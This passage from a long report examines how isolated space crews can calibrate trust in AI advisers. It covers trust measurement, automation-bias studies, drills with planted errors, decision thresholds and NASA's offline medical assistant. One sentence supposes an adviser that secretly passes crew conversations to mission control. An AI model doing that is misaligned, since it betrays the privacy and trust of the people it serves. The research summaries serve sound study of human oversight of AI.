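*COSMIC* (Xygkou-Tsiamoulou, Covaci and colleagues, 2026) describes a companion with an animated face that is meant to ease stress and loneliness and can also guide people through simulated spacewalk procedures. The researchers plan to study up to 30 people who will talk to it for at least 20 minutes a day during 14-day missions at the LunAres station in Poland. In pilot missions, the average stress score fell from 18.4 to 17.0 and the average loneliness score from 40.4 to 36.6.

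Those figures warrant caution. The pilot compares the same people before and after, so relief at finishing the mission could have produced the improvement. The full study will compare its crews with records from other missions and will not assign people at random. Xygkou-Tsiamoulou and colleagues do not say how many people were in the pilot, but it was probably about five. For example, one average of 2.20 with a standard deviation of 0.45 is what five people would produce if four answered 2 and one answered 3.

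The 2.20 rating was for how warm COSMIC seemed. It also averaged 2.20 for "trustworthy", but 4.40 for "friendly". On a separate trust questionnaire, trust was moderately positive at 3.62, and distrust was 2.08. Reporting only one of these numbers could make the same few people seem either trusting or doubtful.

Xygkou-Tsiamoulou and colleagues expect that combining emotional conversation with practical help will build trust. It may well do so, but that would be a problem for a technical adviser, because comforting someone on a bad night does not make an assistant better at diagnosing a scrubber. If a crew has both an emotional companion and a technical adviser, it would be sensible to give them different names and voices and to keep separate records of how often each is right.

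### Three ways to measure trust

Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, sort trust measures into questionnaires, behaviour and signals from the body. They argue that each method captures a different part of trust, so two sound measurements of the same person's trust can disagree.

**Questionnaires** record what people think of a system, and they are easy enough to administer that a crew can fill one in every week. Kohn and colleagues warn that researchers rely too much on a few popular questionnaires, some of which may be flawed, and that other researchers write their own without testing them. Answering a questionnaire during a task interrupts the work, so people usually do it afterwards, when their trust may already have changed.

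This may explain an apparent conflict in the later Daphne-AT studies. Selva told TWiT that when the group varied how often the adviser was right, trust rose and fell with its performance. In the experiment that Dutta and colleagues published in 2025, accuracy had no significant effect on stated trust. Both can be true if people lost trust after each error but had regained it by the time they answered the questionnaire.

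**Observed reliance** involves more than how often people follow the advice, as an invented example shows. Two engineers each receive 20 recommendations in drills, of which 15 are right and five are wrong:

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | All advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer A | 14 of 15 | 4 of 5 | 90 percent |
| Engineer B | 14 of 15 | 1 of 5 | 75 percent |

Engineer A follows more advice than Engineer B but can hardly tell good advice from bad. Engineer B uses correct advice equally well and catches most of the errors. Rejecting correct advice is a sign of disuse, and following wrong advice is a sign of over-reliance, so a drill has to include wrong advice to measure both.

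Behaviour has causes other than trust. A tired engineer may accept a recommendation to get back to bed, and a bored one may check every reading to pass the time.

**Signals from the body** could in principle track trust from moment to moment without interrupting anyone. In *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* (Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues, 2025), 12 people worked with a simulated system that searched satellite data for troop movements. The system was right 67 percent of the time in some sessions and 84 percent in others. Participants reported their trust by moving a slider while sensors recorded their breathing, eye movements, and heart, skin and brain activity. The researchers combined these signals with mouse clicks and background information to predict the slider ratings.

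On trials not used to train it, the model achieved a Q² of 0.64, meaning its squared errors were 64 percent smaller than if it had always predicted the average rating. This is impressive for something as changeable as trust, but the trials came from the same 12 people, and Rindfuss and colleagues have yet to test the model on anyone new. Each session also needed two trained staff to fit the sensors, which included a cap of electrodes that nobody would wear for a year. A faster pulse during an alarm may also reflect the alarm more than trust in the adviser.

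For a real crew, a short questionnaire and a record of drills are enough to start. A particularly useful question is "Of the next ten recommendations about this kind of fault, how many do you expect to be right?" Unlike a general trust score, the answer can be compared directly with the adviser's record. If someone expects nine to be right but the adviser has been right six times out of ten, their trust is too high for that task. As with data on mood and behaviour, nobody who selects crews should see the answers.

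### Enough trust for the task

*Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) argues that a team should keep trust "good enough" for the task, an approach called satisficing. Developers, by contrast, often describe trust as something to increase. The paper is about rescue robots, but the idea applies equally well to an embedded adviser. Trust changes during a mission, and so does the amount required, which depends on the task. The crew needs little trust to let an adviser count food packets, but a lot to let it choose which air valve to close.

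Webb and Hunt describe three things a team can do when the level of trust in a system does not match what the task requires. It can raise trust, for instance by explaining how the system works. It can lower trust if the system is becoming a poor match for the task. Or it can reduce the trust the task requires by giving people more control.

Their framework divides trust into capability, predictability and integrity. An adviser that diagnosed every fault correctly but passed private conversations to mission control would have an integrity problem that practice on scrubbers would not solve.

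The crew should trust the adviser enough for the task, but no more than its record supports. Suppose the crew will let the adviser restart a pump without asking only if they believe it is right 99 times in 100, but tests show that it is right 90 times in 100. A persuasive briefing could raise their trust to the required level, but that would make the arrangement more dangerous. It is better to have the adviser recommend the restart and let a person check it first.

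The same caution applies to trust priming, Webb and Hunt's term for shaping people's picture of a system before they work with it. They cite an experiment in which advance information about a chatbot influenced how trustworthy people found it. Priming can therefore improve a crew's opinion of an adviser without changing the adviser. Webb and Hunt also recommend telling people where the system may fail, which is the most valuable part of the briefing for an isolated crew.

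Nobody knows how well this framework would work over a year in space, because Webb and Hunt offer it as an outline and have tested only parts of it.

### A training sequence

The table sets out a sequence for a crew to follow, based on this evidence. Researchers have tested some parts of it, but not the whole sequence.

| Step | What happens | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Test the adviser | Developers run it on recorded faults whose causes they know | A common engineering method; it does not show how a crew will respond |
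| 2. Practise without it | The crew solves faults with charts and manuals | Tested with Daphne-AT as a comparison, but not as training |
| 3. Practise with it right | The crew learns what it can do | Tested in the laboratory and HERA; trust grew quickly |
| 4. Practise with it wrong | The crew looks for errors that trainers have planted | Experiments have varied accuracy; whether the practice helps crews catch later errors is untested |
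| 5. Lose it halfway | The adviser stops in the middle of a fault and the crew carries on | Untested |
| 6. Keep a record | The crew logs its hits and misses for each type of task | Untested with isolated crews |
| 7. Repeat during the mission | The crew goes through steps 2 to 5 again | Crews used Daphne-AT and Harmony repeatedly, but for weeks at most and without planted errors |

*Toward Trusted Onboard AI* (2025) proposes introducing autonomous software on uncrewed satellites in stages, so that operators gain confidence while engineers check its behaviour. After simulation, one of the first stages is to run the software on old data from a similar satellite. The equivalent for a habitat would be to run the adviser on old life-support records, with the cause of each fault hidden from it.

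The crew practises without the adviser next because this shows what they can do unaided and gives the trainers the baseline they need to tell whether the adviser helps. Everyone should also practise individually at least once, since working as a group can hide that only one member knows how to test a sensor.

Trainers may be tempted to stop after the third step, when the crew is getting good results and likes the system. In the study by Rindfuss and colleagues, the system was always right during practice, and the participants knew it. This works well for learning which buttons to press, but a crew that trained only this way would first see the adviser make a mistake during the mission.

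In the fourth step, the trainers should tell the crew that some recommendations will be wrong, but not which ones. The errors should resemble those found in testing, such as a correct procedure for the wrong filter. An adviser that is right 95 percent of the time would make only about one mistake in 20 exercises, so the trainers have to plant more. They then need to tell the crew the real error rate, or people may leave for Mars believing that the adviser is wrong half the time. Earlier experiments on explanations under uncertainty suggest also including some faults with no clear diagnosis.

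In the fifth step, the adviser might freeze after the crew has closed two of four valves. The crew then has to work out which valves they have closed and finish from the paper procedure. Someone who has only practised with the adviser fully on or fully off may not have kept track.

The record in the sixth step could look like this. The figures are invented, and the last column gives the upper 95 percent confidence limit:

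| Type of task | Right | Wrong | The true error rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clogged filters | 29 | 1 | 15 percent |
| Faulty sensors | 10 | 0 | 26 percent |
| Two faults at once | 3 | 2 | 81 percent |

A short record of correct answers is the evidence most likely to mislead a crew. Ten correct answers in a row feel like proof, but an adviser that is wrong a quarter of the time would still produce such a run about once in 18 attempts. Showing that the error rate is below 1 percent takes about 300 cases without an error. No crew will see 300 scrubber faults, so most of this evidence has to come from tests on the ground. The record on board is mainly useful for revealing unexpected behavior.

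The adviser's diagnosis counts as a hit only when someone has confirmed it by opening the unit or testing the sensor, whether or not the crew agreed with it. The log should also include recommendations that the crew rejected, such as replacing a pump, because otherwise nobody will learn which of them were right. Drills with planted errors belong in a separate log, and each new version of the adviser should have a new log.

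During the mission, mission control can send drills in sealed files so that nobody on board knows which of the adviser's recommendations are wrong. The crew should run them on a separate copy of the adviser with simulated readings. False values must never appear on the real life-support display, because someone could act on them or later mistake a genuine alarm for a drill.

No experiment shows how often to repeat the drills. Once a month is a reasonable start, with an extra session after every software update and before a communication blackout. The drills should become more frequent if people's predictions drift from the record or they struggle in the sessions without the adviser. Those sessions are also useful because skills fade when software does most of the work.

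A year-long analog mission would be a good place to test the whole sequence. *Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage* (2026) suggests using missions such as CHAPEA to measure trust and decision quality when ground control can give less support. It describes a prototype that sends a crew member or a robot to gather evidence about a fault, then revises its diagnosis and leaves the response to the crew. Tests so far have shown only that the prototype's parts work together. Each mission has only four crew members, so learning whether crews make better decisions with the prototype would take several years unless researchers also ran shorter trials with many more people.

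## Accepting or rejecting a recommendation

A crew that keeps a good record knows how often its adviser is right about clogged filters or faulty sensors. It still has to decide what to do when a particular recommendation comes up on the screen. It can take the questions in this order:

1. Estimate how long the crew has until the fault does harm. This determines whether it can wait for mission control and how long the other steps may take.
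2. Work out whether the crew can undo the recommended action, and what it would lose by being wrong either way.
3. Look for an independent check, meaning a test that shares no sensor, data source or model with the adviser.
4. Get agreement from whoever has to give it. The authority table names the person who decides. If nobody can undo the action, a second person should also agree, preferably the one who ran the check.
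5. Act and record. Before acting, someone logs the recommendation, the result of the check, the decision and the reading that should change if the diagnosis is right. Afterwards they log what happened.

Nobody has tested this procedure with an isolated crew. The first three steps are based on simple calculations that use only illustrative numbers.

### Is there time to ask mission control?

The authority table rests on whether a reply from Earth could arrive before the harm does. The crew also needs time to carry out the answer, so it should wait for mission control only if

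time to harm > round-trip delay + deliberation + execution

Suppose the round-trip delay is 44 minutes, mission control needs 30 minutes to work out an answer, and the repair takes 20 minutes, for a total of 94 minutes. If a cooling fault will do no damage for six hours, the crew has plenty of time to consult. If an air leak will become dangerous in 60 minutes, the crew has to decide on board within 40 minutes to leave time for the repair.

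The crew should still write to mission control about the leak, since the reply may help with whatever comes next, but it can't wait for the answer before acting. When a crew does wait for a reply, it needs a deadline. For example, with six hours' margin and a 20-minute repair, work has to start within five hours and 40 minutes, whether or not a reply has come. The crew can run its own checks in the meantime.

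The time to harm is an estimate, often based on the same readings as the diagnosis, so it is safer to use the shortest credible figure. There is still time to consult if the estimated six hours could be as short as two, but not if it could be as short as 80 minutes.

On a submarine or at a polar station with a working link, the delay almost disappears and the total falls to about 50 minutes. With the same leak, the crew would have just enough time to call an expert. During a blackout, waiting doesn't help, so the crew decides everything itself.

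### What would each mistake cost?

Let r be the chance that the advice is right. The crew can make two mistakes. It can follow wrong advice, with a loss of W, or reject right advice, with a loss of D. On average:

- accepting costs (1 − r) × W, because it does harm only when the advice is wrong;
- rejecting costs r × D, because it does harm only when the advice is right.

The crew should accept when (1 − r)W < rD. Adding rW to both sides gives W < r(W + D), so the rule is to accept when

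r > W / (W + D)

Suppose the adviser concludes that a valve in the main carbon dioxide scrubber has stuck closed, and recommends switching the airflow to the backup. If the diagnosis is wrong, switching runs the backup unnecessarily, so W, the harm from following wrong advice, is small, say 1. If the diagnosis is right and the crew ignores it, the air gets steadily worse, so D, the harm from ignoring right advice, is much larger, say 9. The crew should switch if it thinks the chance that the diagnosis is right is more than 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent, even if it thinks the diagnosis is probably wrong.

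Once the backup is running, the adviser recommends cutting the valve it diagnosed as stuck out of the duct. If the valve is fine, cutting it out wrecks a working scrubber, so W is 9. If the valve is stuck and the crew holds off, the main scrubber stays out of service a little longer, so D is 1. With these values, the threshold is now 90 percent.

Being able to undo an action lowers the threshold because it keeps W small, but D matters just as much. If the backup then fails too, waiting could kill the crew, and D might rise from 1 to 81. The threshold for cutting out the valve falls to 9/(9 + 81), or 10 percent again. A crew that had learned to take irreversible actions only when sure would wait too long.

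*Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* (Abbass, Petraki and colleagues, 2015) describes trust in general as a gamble of this kind, with a gain if the trusted party delivers and a loss if it does not. Choosing W and D is harder than the algebra, because someone has to weigh spare parts against hours of work or a crewmate's health. Those are value judgements, so the commander and mission control should make them, not the adviser.

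### How strong is the evidence?

Suppose that before the adviser raised its alarm, the valve had a 2 percent chance of being stuck. The adviser detects 95 percent of stuck valves but also raises a false alarm for 5 percent of working ones. After the alarm, the valve is about 28 percent likely to be stuck, not 95 percent, because working valves are so much more common that they cause most of the alarms.

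Imagine 1,000 such situations. In 20 of them the valve is stuck, and the adviser detects 19. In the other 980 it works, and the adviser raises 49 false alarms. Only 19 of the 68 alarms are real, or about 28 percent. With p for the prior chance, d for the detection rate and f for the false alarm rate, the formula is

chance that the fault is real = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Now someone holds a strip of paper at the scrubber's outlet to see whether any air is moving. If this check is as accurate as the adviser and independent of it, it will confirm about 18 of the 19 real faults but only two or three of the 49 false alarms. If it confirms the alarm, the chance that the valve is stuck rises to about 88 percent.

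A second gauge wired to the adviser's own airflow sensor can't confirm the adviser's reading, because if the sensor is broken, both displays will be wrong. Asking the adviser the same question again doesn't confirm it either.

| Evidence so far | Chance the valve is stuck | Switch to the backup? (needs 10 percent) | Cut out the valve? (needs 90 percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The adviser's alarm | 28 percent | Yes | Not yet |
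| The alarm and a gauge on the same sensor | 28 percent | Yes | Not yet |
| The alarm and one independent check that agrees | 88 percent | Yes | Not yet |
| The alarm and two independent checks that agree | 99 percent | Yes | Yes |
| The alarm and one independent check that disagrees | 2 percent | No; switch back | No |

So the crew can switch to the backup as soon as the alarm sounds, but it should check further before cutting anything. The gap between 88 and 90 percent means little in itself, because every input is a guess. The stronger reason to wait is that the backup is running and another check takes a few minutes, while a needless cut is permanent.

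The prior chance affects the answer as much as the adviser's accuracy does. If the engineer had noticed weak airflow all week and put the chance at 20 percent beforehand, the alarm alone would have raised it to 83 percent. The adviser may not have access to the engineer's observations.

People are not good at recognising which evidence is independent. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged the prices of used cars with advice from an AI that was right 75 percent of the time. Some saw only its overall verdict, while others also saw its separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications. Both conclusions came from the same model, and the researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether the two agreed or not.

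People therefore treated agreement between the two conclusions as evidence that the AI was right, though it was not. Those who could see that the conclusions agreed overrode 25 percent of the AI's wrong verdicts, compared with 37.5 percent among those who could not. Seeing the conclusions disagree made almost no difference. An adviser could mislead a crew in the same way by reporting that its temperature and airflow analyses agree.

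### Following advice that is wrong

The experiments most like life in a habitat use a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes the task. When a fault occurs, an automated aid names the cause, and the participant can verify most diagnoses by opening two to four readings. In two earlier studies with this kind of task, 21 percent and 75 percent of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Few of those who had opened all the necessary readings made this mistake.

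Checking helps a great deal, but it isn't foolproof. Manzey and colleagues distinguish three ways people came to follow an aid's wrong diagnosis. Some did not open all the readings, some saw a reading that contradicted the aid and discounted it, and others looked at the reading without taking it in. Requiring a check addresses only the first of these. For the other two, it might help if the person says aloud, before looking, which reading would prove the adviser wrong, though this is untested.

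Practice with errors seems to help mainly against the kinds of error people have practised on. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, exposed some of their 24 participants to missed alarms during training and only warned the rest that failures might occur. The exposed group was later less likely to overlook a fault when the aid gave no alarm, but no better at rejecting a wrong diagnosis. Drills with planted errors therefore need to include both missed alarms and wrong diagnoses.

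Language models raise the same problem of people accepting wrong advice, and their advice is more fluent. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the group that received unaltered advice.

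Doctors in the trial were free to ignore the advice, but about 70 percent of each group used it, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group without AI, so it shows that doctors did worse with bad advice than with good advice, but not whether they would have done better alone. Still, a 20-hour course did not protect them from bad advice, and few crews will get a longer one.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people learn from experience which assistant to ignore. Participants answered reasoning questions, discussed some of them with an assistant, and could then change their answers. They did not know that the researchers had instructed the assistant's language model which answer to argue for, so that it was always right, always wrong or right half the time.

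When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow an always-right model 67 percent of the time and an always-wrong model 21 percent of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the always-wrong model no less often than the always-right one (48 percent versus 38 percent).

Even feedback had a limited effect. The last question in the first experiment was one on which the participant had felt particularly unsure. The model still persuaded 61 percent of participants on that question, even though it had been wrong four times in a row and they had seen each error. A crew is likely to feel similarly unsure when it consults its adviser.

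Jones and colleagues did not find that the models were generally more persuasive when they argued for the truth, so a convincing explanation doesn't remove the need to check a recommendation. The participants were mostly psychology students solving puzzles, and an engineer who knows the scrubber may be harder to fool. But the engineer will also get less feedback. If the crew replaces a filter and a sensor together and the alarm stops, they won't learn whether the filter or the sensor was at fault.

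Keeping people involved at every step does not solve the problem either. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used AI agents for everyday tasks such as booking flights. Those who could edit the agent's plan and supervise each step fixed some errors, but their trust was no better calibrated, apparently because wrong plans looked plausible. In some tasks, their edits made the plan worse. Similarly, a commander who approves each step of a repair may feel in control even if the scrubber doesn't need the repair.

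Isolation may make a crew more likely to accept an AI adviser's recommendations unchecked. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify independently. Trainee doctors interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* thought that having few colleagues at hand made language models more useful and unchecked acceptance more likely. A crew of four also has few colleagues to consult, and may include no expert on the system that has failed.

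### Rejecting advice that is right

The opposite mistake is just as easy to produce in a laboratory. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes experiments in which students saw about 200 photographs of terrain, each for three-quarters of a second, and decided whether a camouflaged soldier was present. A computer aid also indicated whether a soldier was there.

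In one experiment, students saw an aid's verdict before answering. They erred 27 percent of the time when the aid was wrong and 13 percent of the time when it was right. They were more likely to follow a wrong verdict than to reject a correct one, whether the aid was accurate 60, 75 or 90 percent of the time.

In other experiments, students answered first and saw the aid's answer afterwards. At the end, they chose whether their own answers or the aid's would count on ten random photographs, with each correct answer earning them 50 cents in cafeteria coupons. Among students who had just learned that the aid had done far better than they had, 81 percent still chose their own answers.

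Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the reversal to timing, arguing that people use the advice as a shortcut only if they see it before committing themselves to an answer. However, participants judged each photograph in one experiment and chose whose record to bet on in the other, so timing may not explain the whole difference.

Feedback also appears to help. Abbass and colleagues report that in other work by Dzindolet's group, people stopped neglecting a superior aid once they received continuous feedback comparing its performance with their own. A crew can make that comparison using the rejected recommendations in its log.

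Mishra and colleagues' participants also overrode the AI too often. They rejected its advice on 30.5 percent of the cars, and they were more than twice as likely to replace a right verdict with a wrong one as to correct a wrong one. They made the right decision about 64 percent of the time, but would have been right 75 percent of the time if they had always accepted the AI's advice.

Accepting every recommendation would have worked there because the advice was right 75 percent of the time, and the loss test sets the threshold at 50 percent when both mistakes lead to equal losses. The same adviser would be reliable enough to follow on switching to a backup scrubber but not on cutting out a valve, so whether a crew overrides its adviser too often depends on the decision.

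Professionals sometimes reject good AI advice and sometimes accept bad advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well by itself. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants reported less trust in incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them. The same article contrasts this with 223 dermatologists who relied little on AI and mostly on their own judgment. Nobody can predict whether a given crew will rely on its AI too much or too little, which is one more reason to measure this in drills.

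A crew with at least two people awake could use the effect of order to its advantage by having one person diagnose the fault without looking at the adviser's answer while another reads it, then having them compare conclusions. Their agreement is much stronger evidence for the diagnosis than agreement between two people who have read the same screen.

### When an expert on board disagrees

Suppose the adviser concludes that a valve is stuck, but the engineer is sure it isn't. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* suggests that novices base their decisions on an automated aid, whereas experts use it to confirm their own. This is a reason to take the engineer seriously, because an expert who disagrees may well have reached their conclusion independently, perhaps from something the adviser has no record of.

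Expertise only partly protects people from accepting wrong recommendations. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions had all been right, and a crew's early experience with its adviser might be similar.

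The rest of the crew may pick a side for reasons that have little to do with who is right. Pearson (2016) gave 126 people conflicting advice from a human and an automated tool on the safest route for a military convoy. They trusted the tool less as their workload rose, and trusted the human more as they perceived more risk. But in the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants followed language models more often than human advisers, 83 percent of the time compared with 65 percent. Those human advisers were other participants, though, not engineers with years of training.

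Asking the engineer what observation would settle the question is more useful. When told "If the valve were stuck, this pipe would be warm", the crew can check the pipe. In the illustrative calculation, if an engineer as accurate as the adviser independently found that the valve was working, the chance of a fault would fall back to 2 percent.

A sensible rule is that an expert's objection to the adviser's recommendation stops an irreversible action until someone has run a check or time is about to run out. The crew can still switch to a backup, because it can switch back if the expert turns out to be right. If no check is possible, the commander decides and logs the objection. Without that record, the crew will not find out whether the expert or the adviser is more reliable on that kind of fault.

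### When the crew is tired or split

After more than 20 hours awake, engineering students using the simulated life-support system verified the aid's diagnoses more carefully than they did when rested. However, they performed worse on secondary tasks and were more likely to struggle when they lost the aid.

Crew members' confidence may be less dependable when they are tired. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* reports that fatigue did not change how people used automated cues to search for undersea threats, but it made them more confident in their false alarms. A tired crew should therefore record gauge readings rather than how sure everyone feels.

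Irreversible work can wait until someone has slept if there is enough time before harm occurs. Otherwise, the most rested person should run the check. Ferguson's *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis* describes a Washington State University experiment suggesting that sleep-deprived people struggle to adapt when circumstances change unexpectedly. Someone other than the decision-maker should therefore reread the gauges after a set time, say 15 minutes.

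A crew of four may also split two against two over a recommendation. If all four formed their opinions from the same screen, a vote provides little more evidence than one opinion would. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, teams as well as individuals tend to favour automated advice, and training and instructions do not prevent this.

Crew members who disagree about a recommendation should find out what the disagreement is about. If they disagree about how long they have, they should plan for the shorter time. If they disagree about whether the diagnosis is right, they need to check it. If they agree on the facts but disagree about whether to risk the scrubber to spare a crewmate a dangerous spacewalk, no measurement will settle it, and the commander has to choose. If they are still divided at the deadline, they should prefer an action they can undo.

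### When the stated confidence is unreliable

The adviser shows "94 percent" beside its diagnosis, but nobody has tested whether its percentages match how often it has been right, so the crew should not use that number as r. The crew can instead check the log for the same type of task and see whether the decision depends on the exact figure.

In the invented training record, the adviser's error rate for two simultaneous faults could be as high as 81 percent, so r could be as low as 19 percent. Both 19 and 94 percent are above the 10 percent threshold for switching to the backup, so the crew can switch without knowing which is closer to the truth. An r of 94 percent would also justify cutting out the valve, but 19 percent is far too low. Since nobody knows the true value of r, the crew needs an independent check before making that decision.

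Other AI models might provide a better warning than the adviser's own figure. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors trained in AI assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it deliberately wrong. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a traffic light showing the average accuracy rating from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial cannot separate the effect of the light from that of the benchmark figure.

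A habitat could carry a second and third model to check the first one's advice. They might catch a mistake in the advice itself, such as a procedure for the wrong filter. They would not catch a broken sensor, because all three would use the same false reading and agree.

### Setting the thresholds before an emergency

The obvious objection to all this is that nobody will work out probabilities while an alarm is sounding and the air is getting worse. The objection is right about the arithmetic, but the crew can do the arithmetic months earlier. Engineers, mission control and the commander agree on the losses for each foreseeable action, calculate the threshold, and translate it into the evidence the crew must have. What remains in the emergency is a card on the wall. For the stuck valve, it might look like this:

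| Recommended action | Evidence needed | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to the backup scrubber | The adviser's alarm | The person on watch, under the commander's standing order |
| Cut out the valve while the backup works | Two independent checks that agree | The commander and one other person, after consulting mission control if time allows |
| Cut out the valve after the backup has failed | The adviser's alarm, plus any check that takes less than a minute | The commander |
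| Another action that the crew can undo | The adviser's alarm and one reason the crew can test | The commander |
| Another action that the crew cannot undo | At least one independent check, unless waiting would be deadly | The commander and one other person, if there is time |

The crew now only has to identify which row matches its situation, rather than estimate r, W or D. It can practise this in drills until it takes a few seconds.

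The card is weakest in its last two rows, which cover everything nobody foresaw. NASA expects at least one dangerous failure of that kind on the way to Mars. The thresholds in these rows are only rough defaults, and the commander may have to depart from them.

A card can also go out of date during a fault. The second row applies only while the backup works, and a tired crew busy with its second check might not notice that the fan has stopped. The row should therefore state which reading cancels it, and one person should do nothing but watch that reading until the work is finished.

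## Using AI medical advice when no doctor can be reached

The tests for accepting advice about a scrubber also apply to medical advice, but a patient can refuse treatment. The commander's authority over the mission does not automatically extend to decisions about a crew member's body, so medical advice needs a separate arrangement.

The crew medical officer, who is in charge of health care on board, may lack the training to judge the advice. Wojdecka, Balint and Platt (2025), in *Future Astronaut-Agent Medical Collaboration Opportunities for Long-Duration Human Spaceflight*, expect a long mission to carry a physician. But *Intelligent Systems to Support Crew Health and Performance During Earth-Independent Medical Operations*, by the health-monitoring company Ejenta, describes an assistant for "highly skilled, non-medical astronauts". The medical officer can also fall ill, leaving someone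 with even less training to treat them.

Treatment also uses up supplies that nobody can replace. Rajput, Mayor and colleagues (2023) point out in *Medical ethics of long-duration spaceflight* that treating one astronaut with antibiotics may leave none for a later emergency, which could be fatal. They expect crews to face decisions about withdrawing care much earlier than a hospital would.

A case on the International Space Station shows how much crews still depend on being able to return to Earth. On 7 January 2026, the station's commander, Mike Fincke, had a medical problem while preparing for a spacewalk. The crew used the onboard ultrasound machine, which Fincke called "super handy" in The Independent's *Ultrasound machine was crucial during astronaut medical issue at space station*. But he also needed imaging that the station did not have, according to Dinner's *NASA reveals the astronaut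 who required 1st medical evacuation from the International Space Station* (2026), and he was back on Earth eight days after the problem began. A crew on the way to Mars would have an ultrasound machine but could not fly home.

### The Crew Medical Officer Digital Assistant

NASA and Google have built a prototype for such crews, the Crew Medical Officer Digital Assistant (CMO-DA). *How Google and NASA are testing AI for medical care in space* (Kelly, 2025) describes how the system was trained on spaceflight literature and supports a medical officer or flight surgeon (the doctor who looks after a crew's health from the ground).

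In *Earth Independent Medical Operations (EIMO) Datascope* (2024), Lemery, Lehnhardt and colleagues originally planned to combine readings from wearable sensors and the cabin with laboratory tests, personal medical records and the stock of supplies. They also judged the AI systems of the time too unreliable for long missions. The prototype takes a narrower range of inputs (speech, text and images, including ultrasound). Ejenta states that the prototype uses no personal health information and is not used for operational decisions. A version for real patients would need some of that information, because the right drug depends on a patient's allergies and other medicines.

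Garcia, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Doc-in-a Box*, divide the work among AI agents with hospital-like roles, including a nurse, a laboratory technician and a manager. A consultation has four stages:

1. The assistant asks about the symptoms and the patient's medical history.
2. It guides the medical officer through a physical examination.
3. It lists the conditions that could explain the findings, and the tests that would tell them apart.
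4. It proposes a plan of care.

One AI agent can guide an untrained person through an ultrasound scan of the kidneys or bladder. In a demonstration at the Johnson Space Center, the assistant guided someone playing the medical officer through a simulated case of flank pain, including a scan for a kidney stone. *NASA Human Research Program's Continue Using of AI Technology to Mitigate Exploration Medical Risk* (Le, 2026) reports that NASA has also arranged to use data from UpToDate, a reference work for doctors.

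The first version ran on Google's cloud, which a crew cannot reach during a blackout. To fit the assistant onto a computer that a habitat could carry, Garcia and colleagues switched from a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to one with 24 billion. The offline version tested in 2026 uses RamaLama, an open-source tool backed by the software company Red Hat. RamaLama packages each model with the software it needs, so that it runs the same way on different machines. According to Red Hat, a language model does the medical reasoning and a second model analyses images, and both run on the local computer. The test machine is an Earth-based twin of a computer aboard the space station.

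*NASA tests offline medical AI assistant for astronauts* (Tarre, 2026) reported in June that the system was still in testing. Red Hat writes of a "final push to the International Space Station", but it also says the next step is a demonstration to NASA's leadership, and Ejenta states that NASA is not developing flight software. Planning a mission around the system would be premature.

Google and NASA are working on a robot that could fetch and position medical equipment. Infobae's *Google y la NASA desarrollan un robot que podría acompañar a los astronautas en sus viajes a Marte* (2026) adds that it could help take vital signs. In early laboratory trials, the robot found and moved a medical bag 85 percent of the time, according to TechRadar's *Google is building NASA a robot doctor for use on future deep space missions*. The medical officer would still handle diagnosis and treatment.

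### How NASA examined the assistant

NASA used a standard examination for medical students, the Objective Structured Clinical Examination, in which candidates deal with simulated patients and examiners mark them against a checklist. A volunteer played the medical officer and consulted the assistant. Nelson, Al and colleagues (2025), in *Objective Structured Clinical Evaluation (OSCE) of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Clinical Decision Support System*, report one case for each of three complaints:

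| Simulated case | Score |
|---|---|
| Ankle injury | 88 percent |
| Ear pain | 80 percent |
| Flank pain | 74 percent |

Three physicians did the marking: an anaesthesiologist, an obstetrician-gynaecologist, and a specialist in internal medicine who is also an astronaut.

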